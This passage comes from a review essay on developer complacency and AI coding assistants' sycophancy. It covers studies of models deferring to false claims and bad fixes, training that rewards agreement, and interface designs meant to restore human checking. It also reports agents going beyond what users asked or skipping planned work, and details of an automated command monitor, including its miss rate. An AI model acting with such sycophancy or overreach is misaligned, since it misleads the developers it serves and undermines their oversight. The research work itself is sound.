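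When interviewers asked the students to compare the chatbots, 17 of the 24 (71%) mentioned nothing related to sycophancy. Bo and colleagues sometimes describe all 17 as noticing no difference, but five had noticed something else, such as the tone or formatting. Some students blamed themselves for the agreeable chatbot's poor help. One thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. A developer who explains an assistant's failures this way has no reason to check it more.

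The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to professional developers. The students were novices, and an expert would recognise more of the bad advice. The corrective chatbot also had an unrealistic advantage, because before each reply a separate model with access to the solutions gave both chatbots a list of the student's likely misconceptions. An ordinary assistant would have to infer these. Bo and colleagues also asked students to start with their own theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot more mistakes to endorse. Students who often used chatbots were less affected, so familiarity may help.

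### Agreement and trust

Agreement might still reduce checking over a longer period if it makes people trust the assistant more. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, although they felt they had made less progress with the agreeable one. Its poor results apparently did not lower these ratings, though a study of 24 people could easily miss a small difference.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two much larger experiments, each comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one. In the first, 804 people read a chatbot's response to a description of a personal conflict. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. Their trust in its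 competence was 6% higher in the first experiment and 8% higher in the second. People praised the two chatbots' objectivity about equally often.

Users may have preferred the agreeable chatbot partly because they disliked the alternative. In the live conversations, the other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than an honest adviser would be. Code can also be tested, unlike advice about a quarrel with a friend, so a developer may like an agreeable assistant just as much but will trust it less if its code keeps crashing.

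These experiments are good evidence that an assistant's agreement can lead novices to follow bad advice without noticing, and that people trust an agreeable chatbot somewhat more. The evidence that agreement makes developers check less is weak. Trust may reduce checking, but neither study measured how closely developers read an assistant's code after weeks in which it raised no objections.

### Longer conversations

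If a developer's approvals accumulate within a single conversation and make the assistant more agreeable, it should defer more as the conversation goes on.

Several recent studies seem to show that the two sides reinforce each other. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The simulated user kept arguing for up to 25 turns. A conversation counted as a failure once the model being tested stated the false claim as fact. The last column of this table gives the overall failure rate, and the others show how many of the conversations that had not yet failed at the start of each stretch of turns failed during it.

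| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 | Failed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% | 65% |

The overall failure rate can only rise as conversations get longer, because a failed conversation stays failed. Among conversations that had not yet failed, failures generally became less common after turn 10, so the high totals are not evidence of growing deference. The decline does not prove that long conversations are harmless, since the models probably failed early on the questions where they were most easily swayed.

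*FIGS* (2026) offers better evidence that sycophancy grows over a conversation. In its conversations of five user messages, 6% of the sycophantic failures came in the first reply and 31% in the last. If length made no difference, each reply would account for about 20%. But the later messages also contained more pressure and flattery, so length may not be the cause. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, 7.0% of responses in multi-turn conversations were sycophantic, compared with 2.5% in single exchanges. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both.

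Real conversations can also escalate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs, for example by confirming that strangers were persecuting them. In most groups of such conversations, users sought confirmation, received it and built on it, and the distortion grew. This resembles mutual reinforcement, but Sharma and colleagues selected these conversations because they had gone wrong, and severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

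Length alone seems to matter less in technical conversations. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages containing claims that usually needed correction or qualification, and counted how often the models agreed inappropriately, including by failing to challenge a claim. Placing a long series of unrelated mathematics, science and coding questions before the message reduced inappropriate agreement by about 1.5 percentage points. But in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, agreement rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro after unrelated conversations about facts and writing.

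The simulated users in these studies argue for 25 turns, whereas a complacent developer says "looks good" and moves on to the next task. The closest evidence for this situation comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who wrote messages to sound more or less open to disagreement. Models agreed inappropriately with 34% of the least open messages and 14% of the most open ones. The messages differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that models respond to how welcome a correction seems.

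Users can therefore probably make a model more deferential within a conversation by pressing it or discouraging disagreement. It is unknown whether quiet approval has the same effect. Researchers could test this by giving an assistant the same mistaken request after two versions of a coding session, one in which the developer approved everything and one in which they questioned some of it.

### Memory and user profiles

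If notes about a user make an assistant more agreeable, saved notes could carry the effect of approval into later sessions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested this with real users, collecting two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students, who averaged 90 requests each. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

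| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. This may be because the researchers paired the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer. If so, a company could reduce the effect by changing that instruction.

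Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models seem to have been responding to who the user was.

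The effect was weaker when other text came between the profile and the message. With the long series of technical questions in between, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context. A coding agent often reads its saved notes about the user at the start of a session and then works through thousands of lines of code and test output, so those notes may have less influence by the time the developer suggests a wrong fix.

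Memory can therefore make some models more agreeable from one session to the next. But these profiles described people's lives and opinions, not how carefully they reviewed code. An agent with a note that a developer "prefers quick fixes without discussion" might well object less. The evidence does not show how often careless reviewing produces such a note, or how much difference the note would make in coding.

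### Training on approval

Training on people's ratings can reward agreement. Suppose a company shows raters two replies to the developer who blames the database for the shop's timeouts. In one, the assistant agrees and adds the retry. In the other, it points out that the database is fast and suggests looking at the payments. A rater who hasn't seen the logs can't tell which is right, and might prefer the reply that did as the developer asked. The company then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. If most raters preferred the retry, the reward model gives similar replies a higher score. The assistant then writes many replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

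Even a slight preference can matter in the last step. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the assistant writes a group of replies to the same message, and the training adjusts for each reply in proportion to

(*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *r* is the reply's score, *m* is the group's average and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose three replies correct the developer and score 0, while a fourth agrees and scores 0.4. The fourth reply's value in the formula is about 1.7. If it scored only 0.04, the value would still be about 1.7, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the scores. A weak preference for agreement can therefore push the model as hard as a strong one if the replies are otherwise equally good. Usually they are not, and differences in quality dilute the effect.

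The idea that human ratings encourage sycophancy owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the paper found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested and suggested that people's preferences might be rewarding it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own analysis of three large collections of human choices between replies suggests that the preference for agreeable replies is real but fairly weak. In a collection from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to represent people from several countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, so people were partly rewarding correct answers. But there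 were exceptions, such as when users of the public website Chatbot Arena made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In those cases, the more agreeable reply was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points.

A company can also reward agreement without asking people to rate anything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with 20 sets of such instructions, and then with 20 opposite sets. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first and 36.9% with the second, and the gap grew throughout training. The researchers had chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy, and values chosen at random had mixed effects. Because this kind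 of training does not depend on users' approval, it could make assistants more deferential even if careless developers contributed nothing.

User approval seems to have influenced the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

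Besides adding users' ratings to the training reward, OpenAI had tried the new model on a small group of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users. A company could therefore remove ratings from training and still choose a more deferential model because users preferred it in trials.

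It is hard to know how much of the problem the ratings caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not report training the same model without the ratings.

Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Users choose whether to leave a rating, so the ratings may not represent all users. A reward model trained to favour honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave higher scores to replies with more potential for such distortion.

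Together, these findings make it plausible that approval can train models to agree too much, and the GPT-4o case suggests that this has happened. But the loop also requires careless approval to have a stronger effect than careful approval, and none of these studies compared the two. It probably does have a stronger effect, because a developer who reads the logs can reward the assistant for pointing out the developer's mistakes, while one who never reads them can judge only by the reply's tone and apparent success.

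### From chat to code

Coding assistants can learn from tests as well as from approval. Suppose agreeing with a developer's mistake raises the approval rate by *a* and lowers the rate at which the code passes its tests by *b*. If training gives approval a weight of *w* and tests the remaining weight, agreement earns more reward only when

*w* × *a* > (1 − *w*) × *b*.

If agreement raises approval by 10 percentage points but lowers the pass rate by 30, training would favour agreement only if approval had more than 75% of the weight. The tests in XYEval often caught the wrong fixes that agents made after bad advice, so training on similar tests should discourage deference.

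When a defect is silent, the code passes the tests anyway, so *b* is zero. Agreement then earns more reward whenever developers prefer it, however little weight their approval carries. Tests therefore protect least against silent defects, which careless developers are most likely to miss.

Sharma and colleagues' results by subject also suggest caution about applying findings from personal advice to code. They found a moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. However, they were mainly looking for unhealthy influence on people's beliefs and personal decisions, so they might not have counted a case where an assistant accepted a wrong theory about a database.

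Coding agents clearly defer to users. In XYEval, many followed a bad suggestion in the first message, before the user had approved anything. Deference is therefore a problem whether or not the two sides reinforce each other, but much of it can be explained without a history of careless approval.

### Measuring both sides at once

None of these studies tracked both a developer's checking and an assistant's objections over several weeks. The two-week study of students' conversations measured only the chatbots' answers, and Awan's comparison of developers before and after agents arrived measured only the developers.

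To measure how well developers check the agent's work, the researchers could plant a defect in it about once a week and record whether the developer catches it. An automatic safeguard would remove the defect before release. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting such errors, which they call canaries, and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, so the developers' employer should not see individual results.

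The assistant is easier to measure because researchers can copy it. Each week they could copy the assistant along with the developer's project, recent conversation, saved notes and settings, then give the copy a standard set of requests, some mistaken and some sound. They could repeat the requests as many times as necessary without the developer seeing them, and count how often the copy objected to the mistaken requests and to the sound ones.

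One part of the study would vary how often the assistant raises justified objections. If raising the rate from 20% of mistaken requests to 40% led developers to catch 55% of planted defects instead of 45%, checking would have risen half as much as objections, in percentage points. Another part would pay some developers to review more carefully. If they caught 30 percentage points more defects and their assistants then objected to 6 percentage points more of the mistaken requests, objections would have risen a fifth as much as checking. The loop gain, the share of an initial drop in checking that returns as a further drop, would be 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The loop would exist but add only about 11% to any initial change.

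That calculation assumes that both responses stay the same over time. The researchers could test the whole loop more directly by randomly giving half of the developers an ordinary assistant and the other half one that loses its conversations and its notes about them every night. Within each half, they would randomly give some developers a tight deadline. If the deadline reduced the share of defects caught by 30 points with the resetting assistant and 40 points with the ordinary one, the gain would be

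1 − 30/40 = 0.25.

This would slightly underestimate the gain, because the resetting assistant could still respond to careless approval within a day. Comparing the deadline's effect within each half would avoid mistaking the inconvenience of the resets for the loop.

The study would need about 800 planted defects in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. That is about 65 developers per group, each given one defect a week for 12 weeks. It would probably need more, because a developer who misses one defect is likely to miss others.

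Such a study would still miss any effect that works through training, since developers in all four groups would use the same underlying model. To measure that effect, a company would have to train two copies of a model, one on approvals from developers who had examined the work and one on approvals from developers who had not, then compare how often each copy objected to the same mistaken requests. Cursor already trains Composer on its users' responses, so it has much of the infrastructure it would need.

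## Interface designs that restore checking

A company can try to reduce developers' complacency without knowing how strongly it and the assistant's complacency reinforce each other. If developers check less after a run of successes, their tools can require the same check however well recent tasks have gone. A design can change how much effort developers must make before accepting the assistant's work, what they see when they decide, or how often they have to decide. Researchers have tested how such designs affect people, but not whether an assistant objects more often to a developer who has started checking properly.

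### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface to make people stop and think when they make a decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors reconsider a first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to advice from AI.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

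| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it chose the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the ingredient right despite bad advice, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people rely less on the AI when the AI was right. Judging by the figures in the table, accuracy on the questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

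This matters more as assistants improve. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, forcing with the same effects would lead people to reject about five correct suggestions for every mistake it prevented. That would be well worth it for code that handles payments, but not for a script that renames photographs.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses an interface by user ratings may therefore get one that lets more mistakes through.

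The benefit also depends on the user. After bad advice, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others. The smaller increase could be chance, although both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

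Cognitive forcing might suit an agent's plan better than its finished code, because a plan is shorter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing on plans for writing tasks. Each of 214 people reviewed five AI plans and drafts, three of which contained errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

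The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only compared with the "what if" group, not with people who answered no questions. The result is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. A further analysis found that people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those who answered no questions. But it also reversed the raw results on which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, this analysis would support the abstract. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, which is another reason not to rely on user ratings.

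For code, the content of the question probably matters a great deal, since general checks did little to expose silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A checkbox labeled "Have you reviewed this change?" would add a click without directing the developer to a specific fault. A question such as "What happens if the first payment went through?" would point to the fault in the shop's retry, but a person or a tool has to come up with that question first.

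### Explanations that are cheap to check

Assistants usually explain their work, but these explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Evaluating an explanation takes effort, and Buçinca and colleagues argue that people therefore form a general impression of the AI's competence instead of assessing each suggestion. Any explanation improves that impression, regardless of its content.

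*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. In the shop, a paragraph about why databases slow down under load would be hard to check and would make the retry look well considered. Three log lines with each step's duration would take seconds to read and would show that the database was fast.

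Some designers leave out part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they got a partial explanation than when they got none, and less still when they got a full one. Full explanations were probably easy to check in both tasks. For example, anyone can add up the length of a route. The result gives little reason to withhold evidence from a developer who could check it quickly.

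### Marking the code that needs attention

When programmers can't read all the code closely, a tool could mark the places most likely to be wrong. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates, so the simplest method is to highlight the pieces with low probabilities. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared this method with highlighting the pieces that programmers were likely to change. To identify those pieces, the researchers had six programmers repair each of three faulty code completions, then marked whatever at least four of the six had changed.

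Thirty employees of a large technology company then worked on the same three completions, one with each kind of marking and one with none. They had up to ten minutes for each.

| | No marking | Low probability marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked code left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
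| Unmarked code left unchanged | 79% | 81% | 87% |

Marking low-probability code did not help. Many of the marks were on correct code, such as the start of a loop, and some obvious errors had no mark. One participant said that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". People were faster when the tool marked likely edits instead, though the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. They left code that needed editing unchanged 35% of the time when the tool marked it and 54% of the time when it didn't.

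The last row of the table gives no sign that the marks made people complacent about unmarked code. They left 87% of that code unchanged, compared with 79% of the code in the version without marks, but only the 79% includes the faulty pieces. The study's other figures imply that the marks covered about 23% of the code. Excluding those pieces raises the 79% to about 87% as well.

The danger remains when a silent defect lies outside the marks. In one task, deleting a single marked character made the code pass the tests but left an error in a rare case. Three of the nine people who saw that mark submitted the faulty version, as did two of the eleven who saw no marks. These numbers are too small to tell whether the mark misled anyone.

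Having six programmers repair every change before a seventh reviews it is impractical, so a usable tool has to predict where the problems are. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes one such tool, Spotlight. It uses a language model to propose parts of an AI-written change that deserve close review, filters them in a second pass, and shows the reviewer the few most serious ones with reasons.

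Bad predictions can make risk highlighting a nuisance, and a reviewer who learns to ignore bad highlights will also miss useful ones. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports that risk highlighting added to a code review tool drew 55 pieces of feedback, 48 of them negative, though people with complaints are more likely to send feedback. Reviewers complained about highlights on test files and routine code. The method could also highlight code that had led the prediction model to rate a change as safer.

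### Planting mistakes to test attention

Besides marking where developers should look, an interface can use attention checks to test whether they are looking. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents Clover, a code completion tool that sometimes suggests a line that doesn't fit the task. For example, a student who needs to add one to a counter with `count++` might see `count--`, which subtracts one. Students fail the check if they accept the line unchanged.

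The researchers gave Clover to 55 students in an introductory programming course for up to an hour, without telling them about the planted lines. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more of the checks (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a student who accepts every suggestion must fail every check. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks (−0.26), and those who failed more checks tended to pass fewer of the program's tests (−0.17). With only 55 students, both of these weaker correlations could be due to chance.

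Hutchison and colleagues used the checks only to measure attention, but they suggest that tools could show people their own results. This might help, as feedback may have in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

It would take a long time to estimate one developer's catch rate reliably, because somebody who catches half of all planted mistakes could easily catch anywhere from two to eight of the first ten. The tool would also have to remove any planted mistake the developer accepted, which is simple for a single line but harder once an agent has written more code that depends on it.

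### Reviewing a plan before the agent starts

A developer who corrects an agent's plan can prevent a mistake before any code depends on it. But developers can approve plans without checking them carefully, just as they can with code. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or let them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

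The researchers built a planning tool called Waypoint to make an agent's plans easier to challenge. The agent must list its plan's assumptions, the important decisions and the options it rejected, and the criteria for accepting the finished work. Technical details stay hidden until the developer expands them. The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption or edit the text. Assumptions stand unless the developer rejects them, because the researchers feared that developers would click through compulsory confirmations out of habit.

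In the shop, the plan would have to list "checkout timeouts come from the database" as an assumption. The agent would have to cite evidence for it, plan to test it, or state what would happen if it were false.

Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode in Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
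|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Questions, requests and other interventions | 54 | 83 |
| Interventions about required behaviour, tests or evidence | 13 | 35 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time the agent took to write the code | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |

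With Waypoint, developers raised almost three times as many points about what the software should do and how to verify it. They also took more than twice as long, so they raised only about a fifth more points per minute. Some of the benefit may come from spending more time on the plan.

Agents also carried out more of the requests in Waypoint plans, but Waypoint also made them record evidence for each criterion after approval. Six of the seven requests that agents dropped under ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final verification or delivering the work in small steps. All 32 versions passed every test of the required behaviour, as did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. But the tests were incomplete, and one version passed them even though the agent had skipped the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

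Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed with a Waypoint plan, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the codebase. Their willingness may have been justified if the plans were better, or the well-organised document may have made them complacent. Researchers could test these explanations by planting false assumptions in some plans and counting how many of them developers reject.

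Developers may also review a plan instead of the finished code. One interviewee barely reviewed the code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". A developer who does this will miss anywhere the agent departed from the plan.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Permission prompts appear much more often than plans, and they become less effective with repetition. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who reads every prompt will usually read hundreds before reaching a dangerous command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than from growing trust.

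Many prompts also lack the information a developer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, with some involving both. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Prompts would be more worth reading if they showed which files a command would change and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, whether the user could undo it.

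Most ways of asking users for approval less often have drawbacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) notes that "always allow" rules expand what an agent can do without users noticing, while a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the system, protects users only if someone configures it correctly. A tool that screens commands by risk could in principle keep users secure with few interruptions. The paper described this approach as still academic, but the automated check that Anthropic has since made the default works in much the same way.

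### Letting a program approve commands

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a language model approves or blocks commands in place of the developer. Users who had already chosen another default keep it.

In the design Anthropic describes, harmless actions such as reading a file go ahead without a check, as do edits to files within the project, which the developer can review later. A model reviews everything else, starting with a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again, this time with written reasoning. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something dangerous, as can happen with people.

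When the check blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

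Anthropic also compared the check with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

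Users chose their own mode, which could explain some of the difference. Developers with access to live databases may have preferred manual approval, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both methods worked equally well. Auto mode also suspends the broadest rules that let commands run without a prompt. Manual mode keeps them, so some of the harm in "manual" sessions may have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve.

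Grading only flagged sessions adds another uncertainty, because Anthropic does not report the share of sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose the safety systems caught every session with serious harm, and flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. On the other hand, auto mode sessions may be longer and accomplish more, which would make a per-session comparison unfair to auto mode.

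Anthropic also ran this analysis itself. The direction of the result is believable because paid testers in its controlled experiment also stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the check did. The size of the check's advantage in ordinary work is much less certain.

### Trusting the check instead of the agent

An automated check may only shift developers' complacency from the agent to the check. Developers also get little evidence of whether the check deserves their trust, because they see what it blocks but not what it wrongly allows, unless something breaks. Bainbridge had the same worry about alarms that monitor an automatic system. Adding more models may not solve this problem either. Jha and colleagues found that most defences proposed for AI-assisted programming depend on a model's judgement, and two models can make the same mistake.

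Switching to the check makes some developers safer and others less safe, depending on how careful they were before. If the test results carried over to ordinary work, someone who stopped 14% of dangerous commands would be much safer with a check that misses 17%, while someone who stopped 95% would let through more than three times as many. Anthropic acknowledges this, calling the check "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

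The check also doesn't catch many silent defects. The retry that charged the shop's customers twice came from an edit within the project, so auto mode would have allowed it without examining it. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked.

The argument for the check is that it frees developers' limited attention for decisions where they do more good. They already reject plans far more often than permission requests, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Developers could also start to take prompts more seriously again if prompts became rare. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. With the error rates from the earlier tests, about 17% of the actions the check blocked would be dangerous. If developers had to judge only the blocked actions,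 each prompt would be about 170 times as likely to involve a dangerous action as one chosen at random.

But developers may use the time they save to produce more code. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If they spend the same total time on review, each pull request gets 20% less review time. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review failed to keep up when output rose.

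A fair test would randomly assign developers either to approve each action or to use the automated check, and follow them for several months on their own projects. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is a smaller study of this kind. Participants supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip. Some approve every action, some let the assistant decide when to ask for approval, and others set standing rules first.

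A version for coding would need planted flaws in plans and finished code as well as dangerous commands. If developers with the check caught more of the flawed plans and silent defects, they would be using the attention it freed to review other work. If they caught about as many as before, the check would still be worthwhile wherever it stopped more dangerous commands than they did. If they caught fewer, their complacency would have spread from commands to code, and the company would have to weigh the extra defects against the damage the check prevented.

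## Assistant behaviours that prompt developers to check

A forced pause takes the same effort whether a change is risky or trivial. An assistant can prompt checks more selectively because it has just read the request and the code. It can ask about something the request leaves out, object to the plan or report what it did not test, and a second assistant can review the first one's work. Each of these would give the developer a cue that something may be wrong, which a deferential assistant does not. But researchers have mostly tested these behaviours with simulated users or no users, so the results show how often assistants give such cues but seldom whether developers who get them check more.

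### Asking about missing information

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested what agents do when a request lacks details they need. They had a language model shorten the descriptions of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, mainly by removing code snippets and error messages. A model also played the user and used the full description to answer the agents' questions.

Agents rarely asked questions unless the instructions told them to. When the researchers required questions, agents solved up to 74% more of the shortened tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered to 89% of its score on the full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

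The researchers also tested whether agents could judge when to ask. They gave each agent a random mix of full and shortened descriptions, and either mentioned that it could ask questions or stressed that asking was critical to success. In this table, a needless question is one the agent asked about a full description, and a missed question is one it failed to ask about a shortened description.

| | Needless, asking allowed | Missed, asking allowed | Needless, asking stressed | Missed, asking stressed |
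|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds when the instructions stressed asking. Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly made fewer of one kind but more of the other, and DeepSeek-v2 asked less. All six models are now old, and the test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that explored first and asked later.

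Some agents also learned more from each question than others. When the agents had to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but they obtained similar amounts of information. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it could not find there.

A separate agent may be better at noticing missing information. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent look for gaps in the task description while another edited the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened SWE-bench Verified tasks, the pair solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article summarising the revised study, reports that the same model solved 54.8% without asking and 70.4% with the full descriptions, so well-chosen questions made up almost all of the difference.

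The pair asked questions on 69% of tasks. On the rest, it solved about as many as an agent that never asked, so not asking did no visible harm. Kimi K2.6, a model with public weights, also reached 69.4% with this arrangement, but judging from the article's figures, it asked about 7.6 questions per task compared with 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference a developer would quickly notice.

### Gaps that appear during the work

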